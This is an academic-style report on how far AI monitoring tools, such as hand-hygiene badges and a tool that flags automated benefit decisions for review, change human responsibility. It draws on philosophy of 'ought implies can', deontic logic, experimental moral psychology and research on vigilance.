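# Human responsibility for norm-guided behaviour when AI tools monitor and regulate it

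## Norm-guided behaviour, responsibility and monitoring tools

A norm is a standard for how people ought to act, such as a traffic rule or a hospital hygiene rule. People who accept a norm follow it partly by monitoring and correcting their own conduct, and they often do the same for one another. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now do some of this work. They record what people do, compare it with a rule, issue reminders, block actions, and help officials check the decisions of other automated systems.

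On most accounts, moral responsibility depends on what a person could know and control. Monitoring tools change both, which raises the question of whether having one makes a person responsible for more. The question arises for tools that track the user's own conduct and for tools that help her oversee others, including AI systems.

### Accepting a norm and merely matching it

Norm-guided behaviour is conduct that a person adjusts because they accept a norm. Suppose two cars stop at a red light. One driver brakes because the light is red and she accepts that drivers must stop at red lights. The other driver is looking at his phone, and his car brakes by itself. Both stops comply with the rule and look the same to an onlooker, but only the first is norm-guided.

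As Finnis recounts in *On Hart's Ways* (2007), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a red traffic light can serve as a sign that other people will stop, which is useful for prediction, or as a "signal for" stopping, which gives the driver herself a reason to stop. Hart called the attitude of people who treat a rule as such a reason the internal point of view. According to Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, a person with this attitude intends to conform to the rule, criticises people who break it, accepts such criticism as legitimate, and expresses the attitude in words like "ought" and "wrong". A driver who stops only for fear of a fine conforms just as well but lacks this attitude. A person can accept a rule without morally approving of it. She may accept it out of self-interest or habit of mind, or because she wants to do as others do, and may even think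 it objectionable.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, asks what an AI system would need before anyone could hold it responsible, and argues that conforming to norms is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is not necessary because people hold each other to account for breaking norms. It is not sufficient because the action must also come from the agent in the right way, for instance from a commitment to the norm. As a first approximation, Fleig-Goldstein treats a committed agent who breaks a norm as open to blame, and a system without the commitment as incompetent and so not accountable. This works for a faulty braking system but much less well for a driver who cares only about fines. He understands the rule perfectly, and few people would accept his lack of commitment as an excuse. This is a reason to tie responsibility to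 the capacity to accept a norm and act on it, whether or not the person uses that capacity.

A driver who knows that her attention lapses may buy a self-braking car because she accepts the rule about red lights. When the car stops for her, she has not adjusted her conduct at that moment, but she arranged for the stop in advance and for the right reason. Behaviour can therefore sometimes be norm-guided even when a tool carries it out.

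### The regulation cycle and the nurse

Regulation of behaviour here means a cycle of four steps: setting a standard, monitoring conduct, comparing it with the standard, and correcting any difference. In *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, Scott draws on Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin and finds much the same structure in any system of control, with a standard, some form of monitoring, and an action that brings conduct back into line. Scott does not count comparison as a separate component, but this report does because some tools record conduct without comparing it with anything.

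Psychologists use a similar model, control theory, for individuals. The review *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* summarises it as a cycle in which a person compares what she perceives with a reference value, and a discrepancy prompts her to act until the two match. Someone who wrongly believes that she has already done what the norm requires therefore perceives no discrepancy and corrects nothing, however firmly she accepts the norm.

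A nurse on a hospital ward, the first of two people used as examples throughout, is in this position. She accepts that she must clean her hands before and after each contact with a patient, but she is busy and sometimes forgets. She wears a badge that records whether she cleans them. Hospitals already use such badges. *Fostering hand disinfections in medical facilities* (Russow, Cap and Põder, 2026) describes one that a unit of a hospital in Stralsund, Germany, has used since December 2018. When somebody uses a disinfectant dispenser, the system counts this for the nearest badge, which displays the day's total and a smiley. *Healthcare staff perceptions of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* describes an American hospital system where designated staff must wear a badge that identifies them personally. The monitoring system counts each time they enter or leave a patient's space as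 an occasion when they should clean their hands.

The number of steps in the cycle that pass from the nurse to the device depends on the design. People normally set the standard, as the World Health Organization does in defining five "moments" when health workers should clean their hands, though software can in principle adjust a standard as data come in. The Stralsund badge takes over part of the monitoring. It counts cleanings but cannot detect when one is due, so the nurse still has to compare her behaviour with the standard herself. *Central aspects when implementing an electronic monitoring system for assessing hand hygiene* examines a system in which a tag also logs the wearer's movements in and out of virtual zones around the beds. The system can then work out whether she used a dispenser before or after entering a zone, so it does both the monitoring and the comparison.

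Neither of these systems needs much AI, but some cameras and wrist sensors use it to recognise handwashing movements. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings*, reviewed 45 studies of such technology, most of them early technical trials. Some of the systems score the wearer's technique or prompt her in real time. Others link hand hygiene to access control, so the device helps correct behaviour as well as monitor it.

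### Tools that inform, judge or enforce

AI tools that monitor and regulate behaviour belong to a wider practice that Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) call algorithmic regulation, which they define as sustained, intentional attempts to influence behaviour or manage risk through algorithmic decision-making. The definition covers tools that leave a person in very different positions.

A tool that informs supplies a reading and leaves its user to compare it with a standard and decide how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of a dashboard display of fuel consumption, which may encourage a driver to drive economically. A tool that judges also makes the comparison and reports whether the conduct met the standard. A tool that enforces acts on the result, as an alcohol lock does when it keeps a car from starting until the driver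 passes a breath test.

Responsibility depends most on whether a person still decides. A support tool informs or advises someone who then decides and acts; an enforcement tool blocks, corrects or penalises conduct without waiting for that person's decision. A tool that judges conduct can be either, depending on how its verdict is used. Russow and colleagues observe that data from a nurse's badge could help a hospital find someone to blame for an infection, discipline staff, or assist them, and they favour assistance without penalties. They count a private reminder as a nudge, since it leaves the nurse's options open, and the use of data to compare or sanction staff as performance management or direct control. The smiley on the Stralsund badge is harder to classify. It penalises nobody, but patients can see when it is missing, and the researchers worry that this may cause pressure and shame.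 Classifying a tool therefore requires considering the rules for its use as well as its hardware.

The second person is a benefits reviewer at a public agency where an automated system decides claims for social benefits. Her job is to check the system's decisions and reverse those that are wrong. This makes her an overseer, someone who monitors a system and intervenes when it fails. There are far too many decisions for her to read them all, so a flagging tool picks out the ones that look doubtful.

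The agency is imaginary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that computer systems now largely carry out decisions on benefits, student loans and taxes in a number of countries. Much of the discretion has moved from the officials who meet citizens to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. The reviewer's post gives some of that discretion back to a person, if she has real power to reverse a decision. The table compares her tool with the others.

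| Tool | Monitoring | Comparison | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel display | Display | Driver | Driver |
| Stralsund badge | Badge and dispenser, in part | Nurse | Nurse |
| Tag that logs bed zones | Tag and ward sensors | System | Nurse, or staff who receive the data |
| Alcohol lock | Breath sensor | Lock | Lock |
| Flagging tool | Tool | Tool, then reviewer | Reviewer |

### Kinds of responsibility

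"Responsible" has several meanings, which people often conflate when arguing about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes duties, such as those a lawyer has to a client, from the relation to one's own actions that makes it proper for others to hold one accountable for them. The nurse has a duty to clean her hands before she touches the next patient, and the reviewer has a duty to check tomorrow's decisions. Accountability concerns what they have already done or failed to do. The same entry distinguishes both from causal responsibility, which concerns what caused an outcome. Even that can be hard to establish. Hospital infections have many possible sources, and Russow and colleagues doubt that a record of missed cleanings could show who caused one.

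Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, finds three strands in the philosophical literature on responsibility: liability for what one has done, a duty to look after some task, and an obligation to justify one's conduct to the people it affects. She thinks the debate about AI has paid too much attention to liability, and she puts justification at the centre. She notes that most philosophers deny, for now, that AI systems can themselves be responsible, because the systems lack freedom and the ability to act for reasons. On that view, a person has to answer for what such systems do.

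Responsibility here means rational responsibility, the idea that a person is answerable for her conduct because she can recognise the reasons that bear on it and act on them. This idea joins two lines of thought, one about the agent's capacities and the other about what people owe each other. On the first, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a responsible action comes from a process that responds to reasons, and Christine Korsgaard writes of our capacity to ask whether the grounds of our actions are good and to regulate ourselves accordingly. Buddeberg's obligation to justify belongs to the second. The two fit together naturally, since it makes little sense to demand reasons from someone who could not have considered any.

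People need relevant information to exercise their capacity to respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing lists three conditions that most analyses of responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Monitoring tools most directly affect the knowledge condition. If the automated system wrongly rejects a claim and the reviewer sees no sign of the error, her good judgement cannot help the claimant.

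A person is answerable for an action when others can properly ask them to justify it, and they may have a perfectly good justification. To be blameworthy, they must also have failed in a way they could reasonably have been expected to avoid. In 2017 the German trade union ver.di called on nursing staff to follow every hand-hygiene rule to the letter. Russow and colleagues report that many hospitals had to give up within hours because staff who followed the rules could not keep up with their patients. A nurse who skips a hand cleaning on such a ward can still be asked why, and "there were two of us for the whole floor" may be enough to clear her of blame.

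What people can reasonably foresee also changes over time. The entry on computing describes an early programmer who released a self-copying program, a "worm", onto the internet as an experiment and lost control of it when it spread faster than he expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable, since hardly anyone then had experience of such programs, but nobody could offer that excuse today.

Legal liability has its own rules and sometimes doesn't require fault. In 2010 an Italian court convicted three Google executives of breaking data protection law after a video of students assaulting a disabled person was uploaded to the company's service. An appeal court acquitted them in 2012. Critics of the conviction objected that a platform could not realistically approve every upload. Their legal objection rests on a moral idea, central to what follows, that nobody should have to answer for failing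 to monitor what they could not monitor.

### The central argument

That thought can also be turned around. If inability limits responsibility, a tool that removes the inability might enlarge it. In four lines:

1. A person is responsible for monitoring only what she can monitor.
2. Unaided, she cannot monitor some conduct.
3. A tool makes it possible for her to monitor that conduct.
4. So the tool extends her responsibility.

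The nurse's case concerns cleanings she herself forgot, while the reviewer's concerns automated decisions too numerous for her to read one by one.

All three premises can be disputed. The claim that a person is responsible only for what she can monitor rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. Some philosophers reject this principle, and those who accept it disagree about what "can" means.

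Whether some conduct is impossible to monitor without tools depends partly on the facts and partly on how much effort and spending we count as possible. Google could have hired more people to watch videos, and the hospitals could have hired more nurses. One could therefore argue that the tools made an existing duty cheaper to fulfil and did not create a new one.

Perhaps the hardest of these questions is whether a tool makes the person herself able to monitor. Computers widen what people can know. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, remote-controlled robots let rescue workers and soldiers see round the next corner. But the entry also discusses American judges who used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, in part because the method was a trade secret. The reviewer may likewise not fully understand how the tool produces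 her flags. Buddeberg holds that a person who is to answer for an AI system's decisions must find them comprehensible, know the system well enough, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each case, and have time for a proper review. Without these things, the reviewer can explain why the agency uses the system but cannot justify the system's decisions, and one might then say that the tool does the monitoring and only reports the results to her.

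The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. If a person is responsible *only* for what she can monitor, then being able to monitor more expands what she could be responsible for, but does not by itself give her a new duty. A visitor who could read the nurse's badge from across the ward would not become responsible for the nurse's hand hygiene. The duty has to come from something else, such as a professional role or an agreement to do the job, and people disagree about what is enough.

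Enforcement tools may even reduce their users' responsibility rather than increase it. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek discusses the view of some critics that conduct compelled by technology is not free and so cannot count as moral. If they are right, a device that leaves its user no choice reduces her responsibility, however much it monitors. Verbeek replies that laws and ordinary objects already set conditions on what people can do, and that devices influence conduct without determining it. For example, some drivers got around early alcohol locks by keeping an air pump in the car.

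## What "ought implies can" says about a duty to monitor

The first premise of the central argument rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can". People mostly use its contrapositive: if a person cannot do something, it is not the case that she ought to do it. The principle can therefore remove duties but not create them. With O for "it ought to be that" and ◇ for "it can be that", the simplest formal version is Op → ◇p, and its contrapositive is ¬◇p → ¬Op.

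Suppose the benefits reviewer receives 600 automated decisions each day and does not yet have a flagging tool. She works 480 minutes a day, and a proper check takes her 4 minutes, so she can check any one of the decisions but only 120 in all. Either she has a duty to check all 600 and fails at it every day, or she never had that duty. Which is right depends on why one accepts that "ought implies can", and on what one means by "ought" and "can".

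### Why inability might cancel a duty

Some philosophers think the principle is true because of what "ought" means. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues for this in three steps. Someone who has an obligation to do something has a reason to do it. A reason for action must be a reason for something the person could do, much as a reason for belief must be for something she could believe. Being able to do something, in this sense, means having both the ability and the opportunity to do it.

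The argument depends mostly on its second step, the claim that a person can have a reason to act only if she can act on it. An opponent might object that people have a reason to do whatever it would be good for them to do, even if they can't do it. Vranas replies that a mother would then have a reason to run faster than light if that would save her baby from a train, which he takes to be plainly false. Streumer (2018) also defends the claim in *I Ought to Reply, So I Can*.

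Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, doubts that the meaning of "ought" can settle whether it implies "can". If it did, "she ought to, but she can't" would make no more sense than "married bachelor", yet we understand the sentence even when we think it inappropriate. (Vranas replies that conceptual links need not be obvious.) Kühler also considers a weaker view, on which "ought" presupposes "can" in the way that "the king of France is wise" presupposes that France has a king. Applied to someone who cannot comply, "ought" would then be neither true nor false. He also rejects this view, because a demand says how the world ought to be rather than how it is, so a mismatch with the facts does not make it wrong as it would a description. A demand that nobody can meet will go unmet, and whether to drop it is a moral question. Kühler answers that it is normally unfair to demand what people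 cannot do.

A more practical argument is based on the purpose of commands and advice. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, quotes R. M. Hare's example of a traveller whom a gale is driving onto the French coast. Since he has no control over where he lands, he cannot treat "Shall I land in France?" as a question about what to do. Similarly, it is pointless to tell the reviewer at ten to five that she ought to check another 400 decisions by five. Kühler agrees, but adds that an impossible demand can still serve a purpose if the person might become able to meet it later.

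These arguments support different principles. A conceptual truth has no exceptions, whereas a rule of fairness doesn't apply when it would be fair to insist on the duty, for instance because the person deliberately made herself unable to fulfil it. The argument about commands covers only an "ought" that tells someone what to do now. It leaves open whether we may still use "ought" to state a standard or to lay blame.

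### Which "ought" and which "can"

A person's objective duty depends on the facts of her situation, and her subjective duty on what she has good reason to believe about it. Vranas shows that a person can be to blame for failing a subjective duty even when she has no corresponding objective duty. Suppose someone has every reason to think that pressing a button at midnight will prevent two trains from colliding, but she inexcusably forgets to press it and the trains collide. The button was broken all along, so she had no objective duty to press it, yet she is plainly to blame for forgetting. Bradley also distinguishes an "ought" that expresses an ideal, regardless of anyone's limitations, from the "ought" we use in deciding what to do and the one we use in praising and blaming.

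"Can" has even more senses. It is logically possible for the reviewer to check 600 decisions in a day, since there is no contradiction in someone reading five times as fast. Physical possibility is narrower and rules out whatever would break a law of nature, such as jumping to the moon. The reviewer has the general ability to check decisions because she has the skill, even when she is asleep. To have the specific ability to check a particular decision now, she also needs the time, the file and access to the system.

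Vranas's "ability and opportunity" comes close to specific ability, but he does not count psychological obstacles, so a woman who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still able to do so in his sense. Kühler thinks a severe phobia might be a good enough reason to drop a demand. He also includes inability that comes from a person's official position. A philosopher who knows plenty of sociology still cannot supervise a sociology thesis if the university does not allow it. Similarly, a reviewer who is allowed to read decisions but not reverse them can find errors but cannot correct them.

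It is less clear whether a person must know that an option is open to her. Vranas holds that she must know how to do the thing but need not know that she can. Someone who has never learned chess cannot win a game in this sense, even if a lucky series of moves would win it, while a good player may be able to beat an opponent she wrongly thinks is too strong. By this test, the nurse who forgets to clean her hands can clean them, because the dispenser is there and she knows how to use it. But Kühler describes a man who never receives his friend's email asking to be met at the airport, and finds it plausible that in a sense he cannot go. If "can" requires noticing that the occasion has come, the forgetful nurse may also be unable to clean her hands. How far she can control whether she notices is a question for the evidence about attention.

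*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes a player who must bet on a hidden coin. She wins ten euros if she bets correctly and nothing if she bets wrongly or refuses to bet. One of the two bets will win, so objectively she ought to win. She knows this, but she does not know which bet will win. The paper therefore introduces a subjective "ought" that implies being able to do something *knowingly*. The player cannot knowingly win, so she has no subjective obligation to do so.

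The reviewer has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 50 of the day's 600 decisions are wrong. Some selection of 120 contains all 50, so in a thin sense she can catch every error today. But she doesn't know which selection that is, and a random one would contain about ten of the errors. She has no subjective duty to catch all 50. Whether she has an objective duty depends on whether she counts as able to do something that would take an enormously lucky guess, and the chess example suggests that she does not.

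In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2020) sort ten versions of the principle within a logic of "seeing to it that". Op means that it ought to be the case for the reviewer that p, and ◇p means that p can still come about. [r]p means that the reviewer sees to it that p, so ◇[r]p means that one of the choices now open to her guarantees p. Let p be "all 600 decisions get a proper check today". Suppose she has four equally fast colleagues who could drop their other work to help, but she cannot order them to. The table applies five of the ten versions to her.

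| Version | Formula | Could she have a duty that p? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | Op → ¬O¬p | Yes, unless she also has a duty that not-p |
| Actual possibility | Op → ◇p | Yes, since five people could do it |
| Ability | Op → ◇[r]p | No, since no choice of hers guarantees it |
| Control | Op → (◇[r]p ∧ ◇[r]¬p) | No, for the same reason |
| Normative ability | Op → O◇[r]p | Yes, but then she also ought to be able to do it |

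The ability version entails the versions about logical and actual possibility. The normative version is independent of all three. A person can consistently hold that the reviewer ought to check everything, that she cannot, and that this is a defect in her situation.

The choice of "ought" also matters. Five of the ten versions, including control, require that the duty could be breached, so van Berkel and Lyon define narrower kinds of "ought" that include this possibility. If a ward door opens only for staff who have just cleaned their hands, no nurse can enter with dirty hands, and in this narrower sense she no longer has a duty not to. This makes precise the worry that enforcement tools leave their users with nothing to be responsible for. Someone who finds it absurd that a lock could abolish a duty has a reason to prefer the plain ability version.

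### From each decision to all of them

The reviewer can properly check any one of the 600 decisions, but it does not follow that she can check them all. If c₁ means "decision 1 gets a proper check" and so on, then ◇[r]c₁, ◇[r]c₂, … ◇[r]c₆₀₀ do not together imply ◇[r](c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ c₆₀₀). Each separate claim is true because she still has 4 of her 480 minutes free, which is enough for one check. After 120 checks she has no time left, and checking all 600 decisions would take 2,400 minutes, or five working days. She could open every file if she gave each one 48 seconds, but that would not be a proper check.

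Vranas (2024) has a similar example about groups. Each runner in a race may be able to finish first, and may even have promised to, but it does not follow that the runners can arrange to all finish first together. The runners can't do this because they lack coordination, whereas the reviewer can't do all her checks because they draw on the same limited time.

Duties, unlike abilities, can be combined in standard deontic logic and in van Berkel and Lyon's, so Op and Oq together imply O(p ∧ q), a principle philosophers call agglomeration. If the reviewer had a separate, full duty to check each of the 600 decisions, she would therefore have a duty to check all 600. On the ability version, it would follow that she is able to check them all, which she isn't. So she cannot have all of those duties, and the same reasoning applies to any 121 of them.

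The logic does not determine which ones she lacks. Vranas distinguishes pro tanto duties, which other duties can outweigh, from what someone ought to do all things considered. Each decision gives her a pro tanto duty to check it, and since she can check any one of them, "ought implies can" rules out none of these duties. All things considered, she ought to check a well-chosen 120. A good choice would favour decisions that are likely to be wrong or would do serious harm if they were. It might also include some at random, in case her idea of what looks suspicious is mistaken.

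This makes her answerable for how she chose which files to check. A claimant who received a wrong decision among the 480 can still ask why nobody looked at it. The reviewer can reply that she was checking others, but that is a good answer only if she chose them sensibly, rather than picking the shortest files.

She can also report the shortfall. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, extends the principle to conditional duties, such as a duty to vaccinate someone tomorrow if one makes the vaccine today. He proposes that a person has such a duty only while she can obey it, that is, can make sure she does not violate it. She can easily obey the duty "If you cannot check every decision, tell your manager." If writing the report takes four minutes, she makes 119 checks instead of 120.

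A smaller duty for the reviewer does not lower the standard for the agency. Robert Stern argues that the usual arguments for "ought implies can" are too weak to justify fitting our account of right and wrong to what agents can do. So the agency cannot conclude that the other claimants have no complaint just because its one reviewer can manage only 120 proper checks. Who has to supply the missing capacity is a separate question about duties to create ability.

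### When two duties conflict

The reviewer has four minutes left in the day and two files to check. Each decision would stop a family's rent money, and both look wrong. She can check either file, but not both. Some philosophers would call this a true moral dilemma, in which she has two full duties and will break one whatever she does. If two duties always combine into a duty to do both, a principle called agglomeration, she would have a duty to check both files. Since she can't, "ought" would not imply "can". Van Berkel and Lyon note that the philosopher Lemmon used dilemmas to challenge even the version of "ought implies can" that requires only logical possibility.

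Vranas denies that anyone ever has two full duties at once. A full duty is what a person ought to do all things considered. It comes from combining all her reasons, which gives only one result, just as ten numbers have only one sum. The reviewer has two pro tanto duties of equal weight, so her one full duty is presumably to check one file or the other. Vranas calls this defence sketchy and admits that it does not rule out a combined duty that is impossible to fulfil.

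The strongest sign of a dilemma is that an obligation seems to remain after the choice is made. The second family still had a claim on the reviewer's attention after she opened the other file. But the remaining obligation need not be the original one. Vranas gives the example of someone who misses an appointment because he is unconscious in hospital. He has nothing to apologise for, but may still have to explain what happened. Likewise, the reviewer can owe it to the second family to explain the delay and put their file at the top of tomorrow's pile, without having done anything wrong. This account fits the case at least as well as saying that she broke a duty she could not have kept.

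### Inability a person brings on herself

Vranas's article opens with a dialogue between a professor and a student who promised to hand in a paper by 9 a.m. The student went to the cinema the night before, and at 8:57 he has written nothing. He tells the professor that he has no obligation to hand in a paper by nine because he cannot do it. The professor answers that this would make a joke of morality, because people could get rid of their duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them. A reviewer could try the same excuse if she spent the first four hours of the day shopping online and then said at midday that she had no duty to check more than the 60 decisions she still had time for.

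Vranas accepts the student's premise but not the conclusion the student hopes for. Vranas argues that the duty to hand in the paper by nine ends when the student becomes unable to do it. Even opponents have to agree that the duty has ended by 9:01, since nobody can then have a duty to hand something in by nine. To show that a duty can end before its deadline, Vranas imagines a borrower who has promised to return a friend's rare book by nine but has left it in a distant country. At 8:30 the borrower can buy the only other copy, which would suit the friend almost as well. Clearly he ought to buy it and hand it over. If the original duty were still in force, he would have to deliver both copies, which nobody thinks he must do.

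The person is then to blame for the earlier choice. In another of Vranas's examples, a man who is due to marry in Boston at nine boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. At 8:30 he still has a duty to turn up, and therefore a duty not to do anything that would prevent it. He breaks that second duty by boarding, and his absence from the wedding is a bad consequence of a blameworthy act. Philosophers call this way of explaining blame tracing. Vranas cites a court that reasoned similarly about a driver whose cruise control had jammed while accelerating. It held him liable for switching the device on, which he could have avoided, and not for failing to switch it off.

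Bradley uses tracing to reach a different verdict about the duty. If an action foreseeably causes an inability, and the inability foreseeably causes a failure, the person is responsible for both the inability and the failure. He concludes that, in conversations about blame, it is still true at 8:57 that the student ought to hand in the paper. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because both philosophers blame the student and neither would advise him to start writing at that point.

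Tracing also limits how much a person is to blame for. The reviewer who wasted her morning is to blame for the 60 additional decisions she could have checked. The other 480 would have gone unchecked even if she had worked as hard as she could. Tracing also requires an earlier choice whose result the person could foresee. If a reviewer took the job before anyone told her the caseload, we cannot trace the 480 unchecked decisions back to her choice to accept it.

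Another way to deal with the student is to weaken the principle. Bradley discusses Andrew Bassford's proposal that "ought" implies "can or could have". The student could have written the paper, so he still ought to hand it in. The reviewer could never have checked all 600, so she has no duty to do so on this version either. Bradley objects that the proposal also rules out some duties that people seem to have even though they could never have fulfilled them, including some that involve roles. For example, we say that teachers ought to explain things clearly, and we seem to include teachers who could never do so.

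### What people say about impossible duties

If "ought" implies "can" because of what it means, competent speakers should refuse to say that someone has a duty they know she cannot fulfil. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested this in eight experiments with people recruited online in the United States. In one story, which is close to the reviewer's case, a lifeguard sees two swimmers about to drown, too far apart for her to reach both, and she rescues one. Of the 41 participants, 93 per cent answered that she had a duty to rescue both and was physically unable to do so. They strongly disagreed that she deserved blame for the death. In another story, no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl, but 95 per cent still said that the man nearby ought to save her.

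Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the answer options were at fault. In the first of the earlier experiments, Walter promises to collect Brown from the airport and then has a serious car accident. One answer option was, in short, "obligated, but not able". The researchers thought people might choose this simply because it summarises the story, in which Walter takes on an obligation and then becomes unable to meet it. When they repeated the experiment, 88 per cent chose that option. When they replaced "but" with "even if", and gave "not obligated, because not able" as the alternative, only 5 per cent of a new group said that Walter was obligated.

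They also asked 31 people who had chosen the original option, and who agreed that Walter was literally unable to go, whether they meant he was *still* obligated after the accident. Twenty-three said no. In a later study with clearer instructions, 126 of 127 participants gave answers consistent with the principle. The new wording might have biased people the other way, but in a story about a paralysed playground worker, the results barely changed when the researchers removed the "because" and "even if" clauses. The lifeguard question had the same form as the original airport question, so its 93 per cent is open to the same doubt.

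Some of the people in these later studies who still ascribed a duty seem to have meant a different one. The one person who said Walter was still obligated wrote that he should send notice and appoint a proxy. Others thought the playground worker should warn the children about the broken glass he could not remove. These are substitute duties, like the reviewer's duty to report a shortfall. But a few said that removing the glass was his job.

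The result for self-imposed inability is harder to remove by improving the question's wording. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment about Adams, who has promised to meet a friend at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way, and in the other he decides not to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants were asked whether, at 11:45, it was still true that Adams ought to meet his friend at noon. When the car had broken down, 68 per cent denied it, but 60 per cent agreed when Adams had chosen to stay at home. Adams could no longer arrive on time at 11:45, so participants could not easily have been referring to an earlier duty.

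Henne and colleagues conclude that "ought" does not imply "can" as a matter of meaning, and that philosophers have confused it with blame. That conclusion is too strong if, as Vranas holds, people can overlook what their own concepts imply. He also points out that a jilted bride may say "But you ought to be here!" to express blame, without thinking that the groom still has a duty to do what he can't. Still, a majority judgment against the principle is awkward for anyone who says that the link is part of ordinary meaning, though not for Kühler, who thinks it can be fair to uphold a demand when the inability is a person's own doing.

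The experimenters agree much more about blame. When Buckwalter and Turri asked directly whether Walter was blameworthy, 97 per cent said he was unable to go and was not to blame. Kurthy and colleagues also found very little blame in the airport story. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that in ordinary morality "blame" may imply "can", even if "ought" does not. The Adams case shows that this principle needs a clause about tracing, since people do blame someone who has made himself unable to act.

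People were also less forgiving when the obstacle was psychological. In another version of the airport story, Walter is clinically depressed and is described as psychologically unable to go. Only 32 per cent accepted that he was literally unable to go, and people blamed him far more than the man in the accident. A nurse who says she never thought to clean her hands would probably get less sympathy than one who found the dispenser empty.

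### One word with several uses

Both sides in these disputes may be right about different uses of "ought". In *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"*, Turri (2017) proposes that we use the word both to describe people's responsibilities and to encourage people to fulfil them. Only the second use depends on ability, since it is not worthwhile to encourage someone to do what she can't. Two experiments supported this theory.

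Bradley develops a similar idea, contextualism, on which the meaning of "ought" varies with the conversation, as the meaning of "tall" does. Michael Jordan is tall for a man but not for a basketball player. According to Bradley, the ideal "ought" does not imply "can", but the "ought" of deliberation does. So does the "ought" of blame, unless the person is to blame for being unable.

When a reviewer lacks the time to check every decision, the sentence "The reviewer ought to check every decision" can still be true in a policy document that sets out an ideal of good administration. But it can be false at the morning meeting where she and her manager plan the day. At an inquiry into a wrongly refused claim, it is false unless she caused the shortage of time. An agency that tells her at the inquiry, "It was in your job description", is using the truth of an ideal to support an accusation, and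 contextualism explains why that inference is bad.

A common objection is that contextualism makes real disagreements disappear. The professor and the student seem to contradict each other, but on this view they may just be using the word differently. Bradley replies, in part, that they disagree about which use should govern the conversation, and that this can matter a great deal when one of them faces punishment. The reply is convincing for the inquiry, where it is in the agency's interest to talk about ideals and in the reviewer's to talk about what she could have done.

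### What each version excuses

The table applies the main versions of "ought implies can" to the 480 decisions the reviewer never had time to check and the 60 she would have checked if she had not wasted her morning.

| Version | The 480 | The 60, from midday on |
|---|---|---|
| "Ought" implies only logical possibility or general ability | Excuses neither duty nor blame | Excuses neither |
| "Ought" implies ability and opportunity (Vranas) | Excuses both | Excuses the duty; blame remains for the morning |
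| "Ought" implies "can or could have" (Bassford) | Excuses both | Excuses neither |
| Demanding the impossible is normally unfair (Kühler) | Normally excuses both | Normally excuses neither |
| Only blame implies "can", with tracing | Excuses the blame | Excuses neither |
| Contextualism (Bradley) | Excuses both, but the ideal stands | Excuses the duty in planning the afternoon, but not the blame |

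The versions in the first row are too weak to be much use, since they would let an agency blame its reviewer for not reading five times as fast. Under all the others, she is not to blame for the 480. They differ on whether she had a duty to check those decisions, and the experiments do not settle that. So the first premise of the central argument is well supported if "responsible" means blameworthy, provided that it makes an exception for people who cause their own inability. As a claim about duties, it needs a strong sense of "can" that includes having the time and the opportunity. If "responsible" means only answerable, the premise is false, because the claimants can still ask the reviewer why she did not check their files, and she owes them a reply.

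## What people can and cannot monitor

It is much easier to calculate how many files the benefits reviewer can check at four minutes each than to predict how many of the errors in them she will notice. Psychologists began studying this kind of question during the Second World War, when British airmen over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines on their radar screens the longer they watched. The airmen had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, according to the US National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

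### From radar screens to control rooms

The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a "Clock Test" for the Royal Air Force in which a hand moved round a blank face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, recounts that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline.

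Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied these results to factories and cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which often means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators are also supposed to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though it is there because it makes better decisions than they do.

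*The vigilance decrement* reproduces results from three early laboratories, where observers were still detecting between half and three quarters of the signals at the end of sessions lasting up to two hours. They could not keep up their initial performance, but they could still catch any particular signal, so "impossible" is too strong for what the experiments found.

### People checking the work of AI systems

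In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes code with a "silent" fault that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some ran tests that could not have exposed the silent fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

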